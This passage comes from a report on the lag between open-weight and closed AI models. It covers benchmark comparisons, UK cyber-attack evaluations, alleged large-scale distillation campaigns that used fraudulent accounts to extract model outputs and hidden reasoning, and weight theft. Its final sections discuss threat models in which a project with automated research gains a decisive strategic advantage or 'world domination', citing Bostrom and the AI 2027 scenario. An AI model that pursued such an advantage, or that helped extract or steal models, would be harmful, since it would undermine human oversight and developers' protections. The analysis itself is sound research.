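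For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on 18 November 2025, so by a plain comparison Kimi K2.6 was 153 days behind at release. If no better open-weight model had appeared by 28 May, when the analysis ended, the lag would have grown to 191 days. But Gemini 3 Pro scored less than two points higher, and Epoch's rule can treat such a small difference as a tie, which shortens the lag. When Edwards and Emberson required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

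The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress, which is closer to the stricter figure.

Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was about three months. This does not show that the gap has grown, because Epoch's detailed calculation gave 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and averaged over scores instead of days.

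Estimates for a single model can vary even more. Epoch rated Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model for a time in 2024. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it 71 days behind, using an index from the company Artificial Analysis. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning tasks, the model only matched GPT-4, which was more than a year older.

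Raschka measured each lag on the day a model's weights became public. His figures for 2026 were 95 days for Kimi K3, 64 for its successor Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since its release. Lags are shortest at release, so his figures should be lower than Epoch's daily average even if nothing else differs.

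In June, Dborin (2026) drew a trend line in *Prediction* that put the gap at zero on 3 December. He didn't take the forecast seriously. The line came from one composite index, and when he repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks, he found that the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months.

A developer can also be only a few months behind the leader and still have a much less capable model. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Both scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's main index, but the best closed model by then scored 60. The 3.4-month lag measures how long ago the leader was at 51 and doesn't predict how long the follower will take to reach 60.

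### Longer lags on cyber tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking and related skills. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), it reported that they were 4 to 7 months behind closed models. It had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

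AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro was about five months behind. AISI then tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network, a 32-step task that it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on this test, because it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the cyber frontier even when it was new.

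AISI gave the network attack less weight because it had fewer tests of that kind. A model might also fail a long task because it plans poorly rather than because it lacks hacking skill. The short tasks may overstate the abilities of followers' models that can answer individual questions but can't yet work alone for long.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested V4-Pro on a broader set of benchmarks in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. Later that year, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported a lag of 6-7 months for GLM-5.3 on Epoch's index of cyber skills.

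| Measured by | Follower | Type of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months on average, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Broad set of benchmarks | About 8 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 months |
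| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 64 days at release, 93 by 3 December |

The lag differs for other skills. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. But Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

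### What the measurements can miss

Developers can train a model on material that resembles a well-known benchmark, which raises the model's score more than its general ability. Edwards and Emberson cite evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers put more effort into raising public scores. Public scores would then understate how far open-weight models lag. Developers may also publish only their best results. Epoch AI tries to limit this problem by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards.

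Artificial Analysis rebuilt its main index in late 2026 so that developers could not train on most of the test. On the new version, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Chinese models fell somewhat further behind on the added benchmarks, but the closed models had also just improved, so test-specific training explains at most part of the gap.

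A benchmark can also become so easy that it no longer separates the leading models. If one model answers 98% of the questions and another 97%, the scores don't show how the two would compare on harder problems. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues against measuring the whole history of the gap with one fixed set of tests.

Unreleased models are harder to allow for, because a measurement based on release dates misses any lead a company has in models it hasn't released. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, though the released version wasn't identical to the one announced. That delay of 117 days was as long as Epoch's average lag. Followers hold models back too, so the bias could go either way. Edwards and Emberson expect it to hide part of the closed developers' lead, noting that these companies sometimes withhold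 their best models for safety or commercial reasons.

The way researchers run a model also affects how capable it appears. AISI didn't tune its setup for the open-weight models and thought it had probably underestimated them slightly.

### Catch-up efficiency

A follower that waits needs less compute to match the leader, because methods improve in the meantime. Catch-up efficiency is the factor by which the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls in a year.

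Published estimates of the factor by which the compute needed falls each year range from about 3, through about 6, to between 16 and 60. If this factor is *r*, waiting *m* months divides the compute needed by *r*^(*m*/12). The table shows the results for a four-month delay.

| Yearly factor | Saving after four months | Cost of matching a $100 million training run | Lag of a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute |
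|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 times | $69 million | 10 months |
| 6 | 1.8 times | $55 million | 8 months |
| 16 | 2.5 times | $40 million | 6 months |
| 60 | 3.9 times | $26 million | 5 months |

The last column assumes that both developers always have the same methods, that capability depends only on compute multiplied by efficiency, and that the leader's compute grows fivefold a year, the rate given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The leader's effective compute then grows by a factor of 5*r* a year, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is 12 × log 10 / log(5*r*) months behind. A tenth is plausible. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, used about 9% as much training compute as GPT-5, although its figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

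These calculated lags are close to many of the measured ones. A follower could therefore be five to ten months behind because it had less compute, without taking anything from a particular rival. It would still have to get the same methods somehow.

The estimates of *r* conflict partly because the studies hold different measures of performance fixed. If a study fixes how well a model predicts text, it captures improvements in pre-training. If it fixes a benchmark score, it also captures gains from better post-training, distillation and training aimed at the benchmark, so it will tend to find faster progress.

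The estimate also depends on which models are compared. Epoch's figures imply that DeepSeek-V3 used less than a sixth of GPT-4's training compute and scored higher 21 months later, which suggests that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of at least 2.8 a year. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 used about an eighth of the compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and matched its score only three months later. At that pace, the factor would be almost 4,000 a year. Methods didn't improve that fast. DeepSeek was probably already using compute much more efficiently than Anthropic, so the comparison mixes a difference between companies with progress over time. A sounder method is to find the smallest training run that had reached a given score by each date, but few models have reliable compute estimates.

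Distillation further complicates the calculation, because part of the apparent fall in costs may come from using a teacher model that someone else paid to train.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length before answering, but it did not publish the training method and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days later, along with its weights and a paper explaining how it had trained the model.

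Raschka also gives 130 days as R1's lag, so R1 reached the preview's level on his index, though it did not on WeirdML. The full version of o1 came out in December 2024 and scores 142.8 on Epoch's index. Even the improved R1 of May 2025 scores slightly less, at 142.2, though the difference is well within the margin of error. DeepSeek took just over four months to reproduce the approach, but whether its model performed as well depends on the test.

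OpenAI had withheld the details of its method but revealed that the approach worked, much as the bombing of Hiroshima showed Soviet leaders that an atomic bomb was possible. DeepSeek also had a head start. In February 2024, seven months before the preview of o1, it had published the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1, as part of its work on a mathematics model. By the end of that year it had a strong base model in DeepSeek-V3. The work behind R1 therefore took longer than the 130 days between the o1 preview and R1's release.

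This case shows that keeping methods secret may protect a lead for only a few months if a rival has the right experience. It doesn't show how much DeepSeek learned from o1, because the company might have produced a similar model at about the same time even if OpenAI had announced nothing. The interval also can't settle the dispute over whether DeepSeek used outputs from OpenAI's models.

### What a short lag proves

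Copying would produce a short lag between the leader and its rivals, but so would other causes. Researchers who read the same papers may independently try the same next step. Companies that buy from the same supplier can all train larger models when a new generation of chips arrives. Employees who change jobs take what they know with them. Falling costs help every follower, including those that ignore the leader.

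The leading AI developers stay ahead only briefly, which suggests that they do much of their work in parallel. If a model leads for only seven weeks, which is usually less time than it takes to build one, the developer that overtakes it probably started work on its own model before it could examine the leader. That developer could still have distilled something from its rival's model late in the process, but copying alone wouldn't have put it ahead.

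When a follower stays behind, its lag on individual skills may be more informative than its average lag. A developer that relies on distillation should do best at tasks for which it can collect many good answers, and worse at tasks that the leader's model refuses to help with or that require long practice. Kimi K3 fits this pattern to some extent. AISI and CAISI found it far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, and The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible reason. However, a developer with too little compute for long training on difficult tasks might show the same weakness without distilling anything.

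Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at release and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro only 64, even though Amazon has far better access to advanced chips. Chips alone therefore can't explain the order, although Amazon may have used fewer of them for Ergo, and two releases are very little evidence.

A sudden change in only one route from leader to follower would be a better test, but in late 2026 two routes became more restricted at the same time. Tom's Hardware reported that the United States had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, while American developers were making their models harder to distil. It gave an estimate that the Chinese lag might grow to nine months, from between three and six. If that happens, it will be unclear which restriction caused the increase.

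Researchers could learn more about how distillation affects followers' lag if a leader blocked it while followers kept the same access to chips. They would need to track several releases and compare followers that had relied on the leader's outputs with followers that hadn't. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew by 29 days in a month because no better open-weight model came out, so a change of a few weeks after one release would be weak evidence.

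## Documented copying between AI developers

Most of the published evidence of copying concerns distillation. A company that sells access to a model records who sends requests and what they ask, so it can sometimes recognise a rival among its customers. It has fewer ways to find out what a former employee remembers or what an intruder took.

### The distillation accusations

OpenAI began complaining privately about distillation soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to Taipei Times (2026). In a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February 2026, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work. OpenAI also said it had detected new methods of evading its defences.

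Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges (a request and the model's answer) with its Claude models. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

In September, a second report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), described campaigns by seven Chinese developers, including Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and Z.ai (called Zhipu in China), which makes the GLM models. The table gives Anthropic's main figures from both reports, all of them minimums. Z.ai's total comes from *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Infobae's summary of the September report.

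| Accused developer | Period | Exchanges | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | 3.4 million | Work as an agent, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | 13 million | Coding as an agent, using tools |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million | Work as an agent, software engineering, long tasks |
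| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | 23 million | Reasoning |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | Reasoning |
| Z.ai | June to July 2026 | 3.4 million | Reasoning, cyber skills |

These totals are a poor guide to how much anyone learned. Muennighoff and colleagues greatly improved a model with 1,000 well-chosen examples, so even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have been useful. But many exchanges may never have been used for training. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers to those customers as Kimi's. It says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges to train its models, but Moonshot may have used the rest only to answer customers.

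Anthropic said it had identified the developers in the February report through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This is better evidence than similar answers from two models, which could result from training on the same web pages. But Anthropic published descriptions and totals instead of the underlying records, so outsiders can't check its conclusions.

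Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. If that is right, a follower can start collecting a new model's answers almost immediately, though it still needs time to train on them.

According to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, OpenAI made a further accusation on 30 September, saying it had disrupted a campaign, dating back to July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It found related activity among more than 15,000 users and attributed the core of that activity to people linked to Moonshot. The news site The Information later reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models, including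 Kimi K3.1 Pro. The report was based on anonymous sources, and none of the three companies had publicly confirmed it.

### The US government and the replies

In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). According to ASIS International's summary, he warned that foreign developers could sell cheap products that appear to perform comparably on selected benchmarks, which is a weaker claim than saying the copies are as good as the originals.

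The National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency went further in a joint advisory on 8 September, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. They alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models to train Kimi K2 and K3. They also said that China's leaders tacitly encourage the practice but don't direct it.

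The agencies have sources that a company lacks, so their support gives the accusations more weight. But it isn't fully independent confirmation, since Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities. The government and Anthropic also have interests at stake. The US government wants to stay ahead of China, and Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused, has long supported restrictions on chip exports. It argued for them in its February report, saying that Chinese progress depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models.

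Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's improvements came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture, according to Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. In July, before the September reports, outside researchers quoted in Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, said that the US government had not produced evidence, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations. In its paper on R1, DeepSeek acknowledged that its training data contained answers from OpenAI's models but said they came from ordinary web pages.

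Chen and Zhang (2026) asked Alibaba about an earlier version of Anthropic's accusation but had received no reply when the state-owned Global Times published their article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. The article quotes Tian Feng, who called the claims an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian is not a neutral expert, since he used to run a research institute at SenseTime, one of the seven developers Anthropic accused in September.

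Distillation itself isn't illegal, and AI companies routinely distil their own models. The accusations mostly concern breaches of contract. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using their models' outputs to train competing models, but no court has established that the Chinese developers broke these terms. CyberScoop notes that American AI developers face lawsuits from authors, artists and publishers who say the companies trained on their work illegally.

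### How much distillation helped

Chinese developers' own publications provide some evidence that they train on American models' answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents for The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 to produce training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese.

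These documents confirm the practice, but they don't show that anyone used fraudulent accounts or that China's best models depend on it. The Shanghai researchers also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Glitz and Meyersson found a similar effect in East Germany, where espionage tended to displace domestic research.

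People with inside knowledge disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that none of the public disclosures measures distillation's contribution to Chinese AI as a whole.

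Anthropic says distillation brought large gains in coding, reasoning and agentic tasks in its own experiments, which used fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers had collected. This supports the idea that the campaigns could have worked, but it doesn't show how good the Chinese models would have been without them.

According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, Anthropic says Z.ai distilled cyber skills from American models while developing GLM-5.3. The US government's AI testing centre later rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks so far. That rating is consistent with the allegation, but Z.ai may also have worked on those skills in other ways. Barry estimates that the model still trailed closed ones by six to seven months.

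### When Anthropic tightened its defences

In October 2026, Anthropic said new defences had cut distillation of its models by 90% to 99%. Anthropic can count only the distillation it detects, and what remains may still be useful to a follower. Alibaba's alleged campaign collected nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak. A 99% cut would leave almost 30,000 a day, so a careful developer could still collect, in less than an hour, as many examples as Muennighoff and colleagues used.

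The Chinese developers apparently distilled models from other companies as well. According to the report on GPT-6 Astra, DeepSeek and Moonshot had moved to OpenAI's models because Anthropic's had become harder to distil. In late November, Reuters reported that Moonshot was using models from Google and Meta because OpenAI and Anthropic had shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

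There are signs that the restrictions still slowed some followers. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. New US limits on renting chips in overseas data centres took effect only on 19 November, so they can't explain much of the delay before then, though they could push the release into 2027.

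This is some of the best evidence that distillation matters to a leading Chinese developer, because losing access to the outputs seems to have hurt. But it comes from one anonymous source, and people at a company whose product is late have a reason to blame others. GLM-5.5 is also about four times the size of Z.ai's existing model, which could also have caused delays. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, an improved model built on the smaller one.

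Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that measures against distillation would have an effect sooner, because they make it harder to improve existing models through post-training. Limits on renting chips would matter more for the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models. According to The Business Times' sources, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. A developer that depended mainly on copied answers would be less affected by losing access to chips.

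### Stolen secrets and leaked weights

Linwei Ding, who worked on Google's AI data centres, was convicted of stealing the company's technical secrets. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account while secretly working with two technology companies in China, one of which he had founded. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

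In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets. His lawyers had argued that the documents weren't secret because thousands of Google employees could read them. The jury found that he took trade secrets and meant to benefit China, but the verdict doesn't show that any developer caught up with Google as a result.

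Google discovered Ding's first uploads only at the end of 2023, more than a year and a half after they began, when it was already investigating him for something else. Thefts by more careful people may never be documented.

Companies also don't always disclose the thefts they know about. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that an intruder had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied details of employees' discussions about the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff but not the public. The intruder didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

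Civil suits between developers have been harder to win. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI employees to obtain secrets about the Grok models and xAI's data centres. OpenAI denied this and called the suit harassment. In February 2026, the judge dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to file a new version. She found that xAI had described misconduct by some departing employees but had not alleged enough to show that OpenAI encouraged the theft or used what they took.

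Model weights have leaked too. In March 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024, an employee of a customer of the French developer Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models. People noticed these leaks because they were public, but a rival that stole weights and ran them privately would have strong reason to hide the theft.

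### Staff who change employers

Engineers can legally take general skills and experience to a new job, and a trade-secret case usually requires a copied file. California, where many leading American developers have their headquarters, doesn't enforce most contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor.

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. The group included people who had helped build GPT-3, and they would have known which experiments had failed as well as what was in the published paper. Three years later, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook OpenAI's GPT-4.

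Anthropic's founders could use that experience without stealing anything, but experience alone can't explain the company's success, since it also raised billions of dollars and hired many other people. In 2025, Meta tried to gain similar experience by offering very large pay packages to researchers at rival developers. It made Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT and GPT-4, chief scientist of its new AI laboratory.

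The knowledge such people bring is hard to observe, because neither the new employer nor the former one can easily separate a borrowed idea from one the employee would have had anyway. Hiring is therefore probably the route whose effect on a follower's lag is least well measured, though that effect may be one of the largest if the important secrets are ideas that one person can pass on.

### Published methods and models

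The clearest case of one developer adopting another's invention is OpenAI's use of the transformer, which Google had published openly. *Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper by Google researchers, introduced this type of neural network, which can relate all the words in a passage to one another at once. OpenAI used it the following year in its first GPT ("generative pre-trained transformer") model. OpenAI, rather than Google, then used the technology to build the first chatbot with a mass audience. Most leading language models still use some version of the transformer.

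Published weights can save a follower even more work. After a Mistral model leaked in 2024, the company's chief executive said Mistral had made it by further training Meta's open-weight Llama 2. Mistral did this to get a model to its first customers quickly. Meta had given permission for such uses, so nobody accused Mistral of theft.

It is much clearer what the follower took in these cases than in the distillation disputes, because the leader published the original and the follower acknowledged using it. These cases also show that a follower can gain a great deal without wrongdoing.

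### What the defences cost

Developers protect their models' outputs mainly by hiding the written reasoning, watching for suspicious patterns of use and limiting who can open an account. Hiding the reasoning also keeps it from honest customers, who might want to know why a model made a mistake, and from outside researchers who study whether the written reasoning reflects how a model reached its answer. People setting up fraudulent accounts most often abused the programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, so Anthropic has tightened its checks on these groups, which also makes access harder for genuine applicants.

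CNN Chile reports that Anthropic acknowledged other drawbacks of its new defences in October. Some developers had to update their software to work with them. The filters mistakenly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, so an honest customer might occasionally pay for a request that was blocked by mistake. The company also said it had turned away significant revenue from distillers.

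That lost revenue gives developers a reason to let others block distillers. If Anthropic refuses a distiller and Google accepts it, Google earns the money and the distiller still gets good answers. Anthropic has asked other developers and the cloud companies that resell its models to adopt similar defences. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026), the cybersecurity writer Tom Uren doubted that the US government's plan would worry Chinese developers much.

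Anthropic expects the contest to continue and said it had not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to defeat the new defences. Its early results may therefore overstate how well the defences will work later.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND described 38 ways an attacker might steal an AI model's weights and defined five levels of security. They recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely controlled systems, giving fewer people access and preparing for dishonest insiders. They thought the highest level, intended to stop the most capable governments, was not yet achievable.

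These measures can slow the leader's research, because researchers need access to the weights to run experiments and they learn from colleagues' results. Google let thousands of employees read the documents Ding copied, which made the documents easier to steal but presumably also helped those employees do their jobs.

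## Whether automated research would let a leader outrun its imitators

The lags measured so far come from a period when people did most AI research. If AI takes over that work, a leader can use its best model to build a better one, and followers might fall behind faster than copying lets them catch up. No developer has yet fully automated its research, so most of the evidence consists of arguments, forecasts and invented scenarios. These are weaker evidence than a measured lag, but a few measurements from 2026 help to test them.

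### The debate of 2008

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this question on a blog in late 2008. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected AI to develop gradually, like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many people inventing technologies that others built on. Innovations would spread between projects, so none would get far ahead. Yudkowsky expected an AI that could improve its own design to get better so quickly that one project would get far ahead of all the others.

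In the collected debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed an imaginary company that makes tools for building better tools, keeps the best ones for itself and eventually outcompetes the world. Hanson doubted that this would work and cited Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team built advanced computer tools to improve its own work but never got far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky replied that the tools sped up only a small part of the team's work and left the engineers' brains unchanged, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would be improving its own ability to think.

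Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether AI projects could use each other's work. Hanson expected projects that shared components to beat one that built everything itself, while Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to transfer what one AI had learned to another with a different design. Later developments favour Hanson on this point, since most leading models share the transformer design and distillation works between different base models.

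### Lags and takeoffs

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asked whether the first project to build a superintelligent AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough for "complete world domination". His answer depended on the time lag between the leader and its closest follower, and on how long the takeoff lasts, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

Bostrom looked at lags in races between states. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did, and the United States launched its first astronaut less than a month after the Soviet Union did. Lags of a few months to a few years were typical. If an AI takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second one starts, but if it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together. A takeoff lasting months or a few years could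 have either outcome.

The Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt and Ord likewise thought that a slow takeoff could give competitors time to catch up. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that even a slow takeoff might not give them enough time. If AI makes technology advance ten times faster, a three-year lead is equivalent to a 30-year lead at the old pace. If technology advances a hundred times faster, a lead of less than four months is equivalent to the same 30 years. A project might keep such a lead partly by hoarding its innovations.

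Kokotajlo's argument fails if secrets also leak ten times faster. A three-year lead then shrinks to less than four months, and in that time the leader, working ten times faster, makes only as much progress as it used to make in three years.

He later decided that a key part of his argument was flawed, because a decisive advantage is less likely when progress is spread across more projects. A project can hoard only its own discoveries. Suppose twenty projects each make 5% of the world's innovations, and one keeps its innovations secret for a year while using everyone else's. It gains 5% of a year's progress on the others. Even if the field moves ten times faster, that lead is only six months of progress at the old pace. Hoarding is much more effective if one developer makes most of the discoveries, as it might if it were the only one with an automated researcher.

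### The same lag, a larger gap

Suppose a follower is four months behind when the leader automates its research and starts to work five times faster. The follower reaches the same stage four months later. By then the leader has made as much further progress as it would have made in 20 months at the old pace. Both now work five times faster, so the follower needs four months to catch up to that point. The follower is still four months behind, but the gap in ability is five times as large.

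The table converts the gap into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the recent rate of 14 points a year.

| Speed of research | Leader's progress in four months, at the old pace | Gap on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 months | 5 points |
| 2 times faster | 8 months | 9 points |
| 3 times faster | 12 months | 14 points |
| 5 times faster | 20 months | 23 points |

A gap of 23 points is about the difference between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Measuring the lag in months would miss this change. But a company or an army competing with the leader faces the model the leader has now, and catching up in four months may be too late.

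If the follower can't automate its own research, its lag grows. After a year at the old pace, it would be where the leader had been about ten months earlier, and it would need another 52 months at that pace to reach where the leader was by then.

Automation could also help followers by making other people's work easier to reproduce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mastered the test fifteen months later. Rebuilding a secret method without its code is much harder. But if automation cut the follower's lag from four months to one while making research five times faster, the leader would be ahead by five months of progress at the old pace, only slightly more than the original four.

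### Models that stay inside the company

A leader can make copying harder by using its automated researcher only internally. Rivals then can't distil the model by querying it, and they have no published weights to download. They can still hire people who worked on it, but as AI does more of the research, fewer people may know the important details. Rivals can't hire the AI away, though somebody could still obtain secrets by tricking it or breaking into the systems it runs on.

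A company may use a new model for weeks before outsiders can study it. Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduced an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from about $150 in July 2026 to about $600 by late August. He guessed that staff had gained access to the model that OpenAI released in early September as GPT-6 Astra. If he was right, OpenAI's researchers had the model about five weeks before customers did.

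A company that keeps its best model secret can't earn money by selling access to it, and it needs money to buy chips. The models it does sell may also reveal some of what the secret model discovered. Followers can distil those models, although they will get the improvements later.

Theft is the main remaining way to get the automated researcher itself. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, a fictional American company called OpenBrain keeps its best models for its own research. In January 2027, its model Agent-2 triples the pace at which the company's algorithms improve. Chinese spies steal the model's weights the next month and give them to a rival developer, DeepCent.

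The theft doesn't let DeepCent catch up for long. By September, OpenBrain's Agent-4 model is improving the company's algorithms 50 times faster than people could alone, and DeepCent is about two months behind. If both companies worked at that speed, they would make more progress in two months than in eight years at the old pace. OpenBrain also has more chips, and the stolen model is already out of date.

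Chips still matter after a theft. Suppose a thief steals the leader's current model and is briefly level with it, but the leader has enough chips to do research at five times the old pace and the thief can manage only twice the old pace. The gap then grows each month by three months of progress at the old pace, reaching a full year's worth after four months. The thief would have to steal repeatedly to keep up.

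The scenario describes a plausible way for a leader to extend its lead, but it doesn't show that this is likely. Its dates and speeds are assumptions, and a different assumption about how often secrets leak would change the outcome.

### How much chips limit both sides

Automated researchers still have to wait for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and most of the rest to experiments. If half of a project's time goes to thinking and programming and half to waiting for results, making the first half ten times faster would make the whole project only 1.8 times as fast, and making it instantaneous would only double the project's speed.

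This limit slows the leader, but it doesn't necessarily help a follower, which may have even fewer chips. Some methods also work better for developers with more compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better pre-training algorithms reduce the compute needed by a factor of 2.5 a year at the frontier but only 1.5 at small scale. They illustrate the extreme case with the formula

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

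where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower has 10, and a discovery raises *A* from 10 to 100. The leader's capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000. If the follower steals the discovery, its capability stays at 100, because it doesn't have enough chips to benefit. Real methods are probably less extreme, but a stolen method may be worth much less to the follower than to the leader.

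### Outgrowing everyone else

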